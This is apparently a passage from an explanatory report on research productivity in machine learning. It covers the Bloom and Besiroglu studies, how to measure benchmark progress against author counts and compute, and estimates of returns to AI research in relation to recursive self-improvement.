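Between 2012 and 2020, the two fields handled saturated tests differently. Image classification researchers kept using ImageNet, while language processing researchers replaced SQuAD 1.1 and GLUE within about two years. This fits Koch and colleagues' data, which show that language researchers created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer. Ott and colleagues cite the 2021 AI Index, an annual review, which found that gains in computer vision were flattening while language models were outpacing the available tests. The choice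 of tests would have produced part of that difference even if both fields had improved at the same steady rate. It does not fully explain the ImageNet slowdown, which also appears on the rebuilt test, where the best models had much more room to improve.

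## Measured progress set against research effort

Benchmark results over time don't measure the research effort behind them. If a benchmark's record improves by the same amount each year while the number of researchers grows tenfold, progress looks steady, but each researcher ends up adding only a tenth as much. Progress would slow once the number of researchers stopped growing.

### Research productivity

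The best-known study of this problem outside machine learning is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in its final form in 2020. They define

research productivity = growth rate of a technology / number of researchers

The number of researchers here is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. This is the number of people the whole budget could have hired, even if part of it went on equipment.

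Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for over four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. A group of researchers large enough to produce 35% annual growth at the start would therefore have produced only about 2% at the end. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, although a chart of transistor counts shows no slowdown. Bloom and colleagues also find that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and for the US economy as a whole.

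### Duplication and difficulty

Research productivity can fall for two different reasons, which economists separate with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology or knowledge, I is the research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how growth changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice the growth because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how growth depends on existing knowledge. If β is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

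Suppose both exponents are 0.5, and one unit of researchers starts with one unit of knowledge and growth of 10% a year.

| Knowledge | Researchers | Growth rate | Growth per unit of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 2.5% |

If the number of researchers quadruples and knowledge stays the same, productivity halves because researchers duplicate each other's work. It also halves if knowledge quadruples and the number of researchers stays the same, because improvements are harder to find. When both quadruple, growth is back at 10% and a chart would show steady progress, but productivity is a quarter of what it was.

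Earlier knowledge still helps in this example, because one unit of researchers adds 0.1 units of knowledge a year at the start and 0.2 units once knowledge has quadrupled. The percentage gain still halves, because the stock of knowledge has grown more than the yearly addition to it.

### Besiroglu's study of 93 benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to 93 machine learning benchmarks in a master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The benchmarks come from computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs, according to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different authors who published on each topic, using Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and arXiv.

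Besiroglu found that adding researchers brought diminishing returns and that earlier progress made later progress easier. The second effect did not make up for the first, and research productivity fell by 4% to 26%, depending on the field and the statistical model.

These declines are most plausibly yearly rates. In computer vision, research effort grew about tenfold with no visible increase in the pace of progress, and the newsletter reports the same pattern in the other two fields. If effort rises tenfold and the pace stays constant, productivity falls by about 90%, which takes about eight years at 26% a year. A total decline of only 26% would be too small to match the tenfold rise in effort.

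Scores near a ceiling have little room to rise, which could make researchers look less productive than they are. Besiroglu tested whether this explained the decline and concluded that most of it remained after accounting for ceilings. The ImageNet results support this conclusion, since progress after 2015 also slowed on the rebuilt test, where the best models had more room to improve. Ceilings probably matter more for language benchmarks such as SQuAD and GLUE, where models nearly reached the ceiling within about two years.

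For graph learning, noise may be a bigger problem than ceilings. No Cora record after GCN clearly beat the one before it, so estimates of the change in productivity over those years depend on differences that may be due to chance. Records also tend to rise when more teams compete, even if their models are no better. This adds to measured progress in a growing field and would make the decline in productivity look smaller than it was.

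### What a count of authors measures

The author count gives the same weight to someone who wrote one paper on medical scans as to someone who spent a year trying to improve ImageNet accuracy. If a growing share of vision researchers worked on problems that the benchmarks don't cover, productivity on the benchmarks fell by less than the author count suggests.

Critics of Bloom and colleagues raise the same objection about crops, because breeders also work on resistance to pests and drought. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun replies that research on corn grew six- to twentyfold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for productivity to have stayed constant. It finds such a large fall hard to believe.

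By the same arithmetic, the share of vision research aimed at the benchmarks would have had to fall by 90%. This is still a large shift, but less far-fetched than for corn because machine-learning researchers keep inventing new tasks. Even the ImageNet contest drew fewer entries in its last year than in the year before. Some of the measured decline therefore probably reflects a move to other problems, though probably not all of it does.

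How broadly researchers define a field also affects the result. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Few people worked on deep learning for images in 2012, but computer vision was already an established field. Counting only the deep learning researchers makes measured effort grow faster and measured productivity fall further.

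A count of people also doesn't account for differences in ability. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, argues that even weighting by wages doesn't solve this. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's salary at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. In machine learning the bias could go either way, since the field attracted many exceptional researchers and many beginners in the same years.

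It is also hard to show that effort influenced progress at all. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, research effort and the level of economic productivity rise together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the knowledge equation to these data, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Besiroglu's 93 benchmarks offer more variation than a single national series, but rapid progress may have attracted researchers as well as resulting from their work. Many people presumably took up deep learning because AlexNet had done so well.

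### Productivity on different scales

The most damaging criticism of the Bloom study concerns how it counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, and by that measure research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that this result depends on the definition. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show research productivity rising 64,197-fold.

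Guzey and colleagues also object that the study changes its scale between cases. For medicine, it measures progress in years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy had risen roughly in a straight line. If the scale is chosen to make past progress look steady, the measured change in productivity depends almost entirely on how many researchers are counted.

An OECD chapter uses crop yields to illustrate the disagreement. If the same research effort adds the same amount to yields every year, the growth rate falls as yields rise, for instance from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would interpret this as declining research productivity, while their critics would say researchers were achieving as much as before.

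What's New Under the Sun uses growth theory to defend the percentage scale. Research equipment improves as the economy grows, so a constant number of researchers should be able to sustain steady percentage growth. The data are a fair test of this theory and contradict its prediction, but they do not show that ideas in the everyday sense have become scarcer. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

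Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow by a fixed percentage forever, as the knowledge equation requires of its measure of progress. One alternative is the odds of a correct answer, whose growth rate is the yearly gain in log-odds. Another is efficiency in reaching a fixed accuracy, which Hernandez and Brown studied.

The next table applies these choices to the ImageNet results from earlier sections. For illustration, it assumes that research effort tripled from 2012–2015 to 2017–2020 and that efficiency improved at a constant rate.

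| Measure of progress | Yearly pace, 2012–2015 | Yearly pace, 2017–2020 | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, ImageNet images only | 6.5 | 1.0 | 19-fold |
| Points, extra data allowed | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10-fold |
| Log-odds, ImageNet images only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 12-fold |
| Log-odds, extra data allowed | 0.31 | 0.16 | 6-fold |
| Compute for AlexNet's accuracy | Halves every 16 months | Halves every 16 months | 3-fold |

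The size of the decline in productivity varies more than sixfold depending on the measure and the rule on extra data, so a single figure means little unless both are stated. It is more certain that productivity fell, because research effort tripled while the pace of progress did not rise on any of these measures. Only a scale that stretched the top of the range far more than log-odds does could reverse this result.

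### Compute as a second input

Author counts leave out computing power, which earned about as much credit as better algorithms for ImageNet's gains. Douglas and Verstyuk, whose index of thousands of benchmarks appeared in an earlier section, include it in a standard economic formula:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K is the computing power available in the United States, L is the number of people employed as computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is a productivity term. Doubling computing power alone raises output by 15%, doubling the workforce alone raises it by 74%, and doubling both doubles output.

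Douglas and Verstyuk take their exponents from data on American firms that sell research services rather than from AI data, which prevents them from choosing exponents to suit their curves. Employees receive about 80% of the value these firms add, and under the usual assumptions about competitive markets, that share equals the exponent on labour. However, the industry covers all kinds of science, and compute probably matters more in AI research than in most other fields.

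With these exponents, the formula accounts for 66% of the variation in ImageNet scores (12 observations) and 71% in Penn Treebank scores (nine observations). Douglas and Verstyuk rescaled each series to a common unit before comparing them, so the fit mainly shows that the curves have similar shapes, as many pairs of steadily rising series would.

The formula better matches the number of AI papers, which doubles about every ten years. If computing power doubles every two years, an exponent of 0.2 means that output doubles every ten years even with no new researchers. But the benchmark index doubles every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that it grew faster because AI took a growing share of all computing. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also cite a finding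 that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over those years. At that rate, the formula has output doubling every two and a half years, close to the growth of the index.

If this is right, leaving out compute understates the decline in productivity. Suppose the number of authors grows tenfold over five years while compute doubles every six months, growing about a thousandfold. By Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, combined effort then grows 25-fold. If the pace of progress stays the same, output per unit of effort falls by a factor of 25, compared with a factor of 10 when only authors are counted.

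The formula cannot be used to test for such a decline, because Douglas and Verstyuk treat A as constant apart from random variation, though they acknowledge that it might be growing. The formula also links inputs to the level of output, while the knowledge equation links them to the growth of output. With a fixed number of people and computers, the formula predicts a fixed number of papers a year, which is reasonable, but it also predicts that benchmark records would stop rising. Its conclusion that output rises almost in proportion to the number of researchers conflicts with Besiroglu's finding of diminishing returns, but only Besiroglu estimated the relationship from machine-learning data.

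The formula may also overstate how easily computers can replace people. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labour, while Douglas and Verstyuk's formula implies a value of 1. A value below 1 means a shortage of either input holds back research more than their formula predicts.

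### Estimates of returns since 2024

Later studies focus on the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r. When effort and technology both grow at constant rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of effort. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months. The number of authors on papers about both computer vision and deep learning doubled about every 13 months, so r is about 1.45.

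A fuller statistical analysis gave an estimate of 1.44, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. For reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, the estimate was 1.58, with an interval of 0.46 to 3.67. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the study that produced these estimates as the most detailed so far on returns to software research, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

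Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months while the number of authors doubles every 13, growth per author halves every 13 months even though r is 1.45. The value of r matters most if AI systems take over the research, because better software would then enlarge the workforce that improves it. Progress would speed up if r were above 1, because this feedback would outweigh diminishing returns, and would gradually slow if r were below 1.

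The estimates for AI cluster slightly above that threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts returns for efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). In Tadepalli's model, progress speeds up by itself only if AI systems also learn to do new research tasks fast enough, which happens in 49% of simulations.

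None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether r is above or below 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. The vision estimate is equally uncertain because its nine-month doubling time comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet study, where the interval runs from about 4 to 25 months. With the same growth in authors, a doubling time of 4 months would make r about 3.3, and one of 25 months would make it about 0.5.

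Erdil and colleagues had much better data for the computer chess program Stockfish than for computer vision, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives returns of 2.4, but fitting the knowledge equation to the full record gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the simple calculation can be badly misleading. For computer vision they had only one long-run doubling time, so nobody can check whether a detailed record would change the estimate as much.

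If researchers also used more compute to run ever larger experiments, counting authors understates the growth in research effort and makes returns look too high. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore treats research compute and labour as separate inputs. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a self-sustaining acceleration is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though whether they must is unknown.

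*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies another weak assumption, that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Some of the progress these studies credit to research effort may therefore have come from larger computing budgets, which would also make the returns look too high. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates require data on how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and most of that data is not public.
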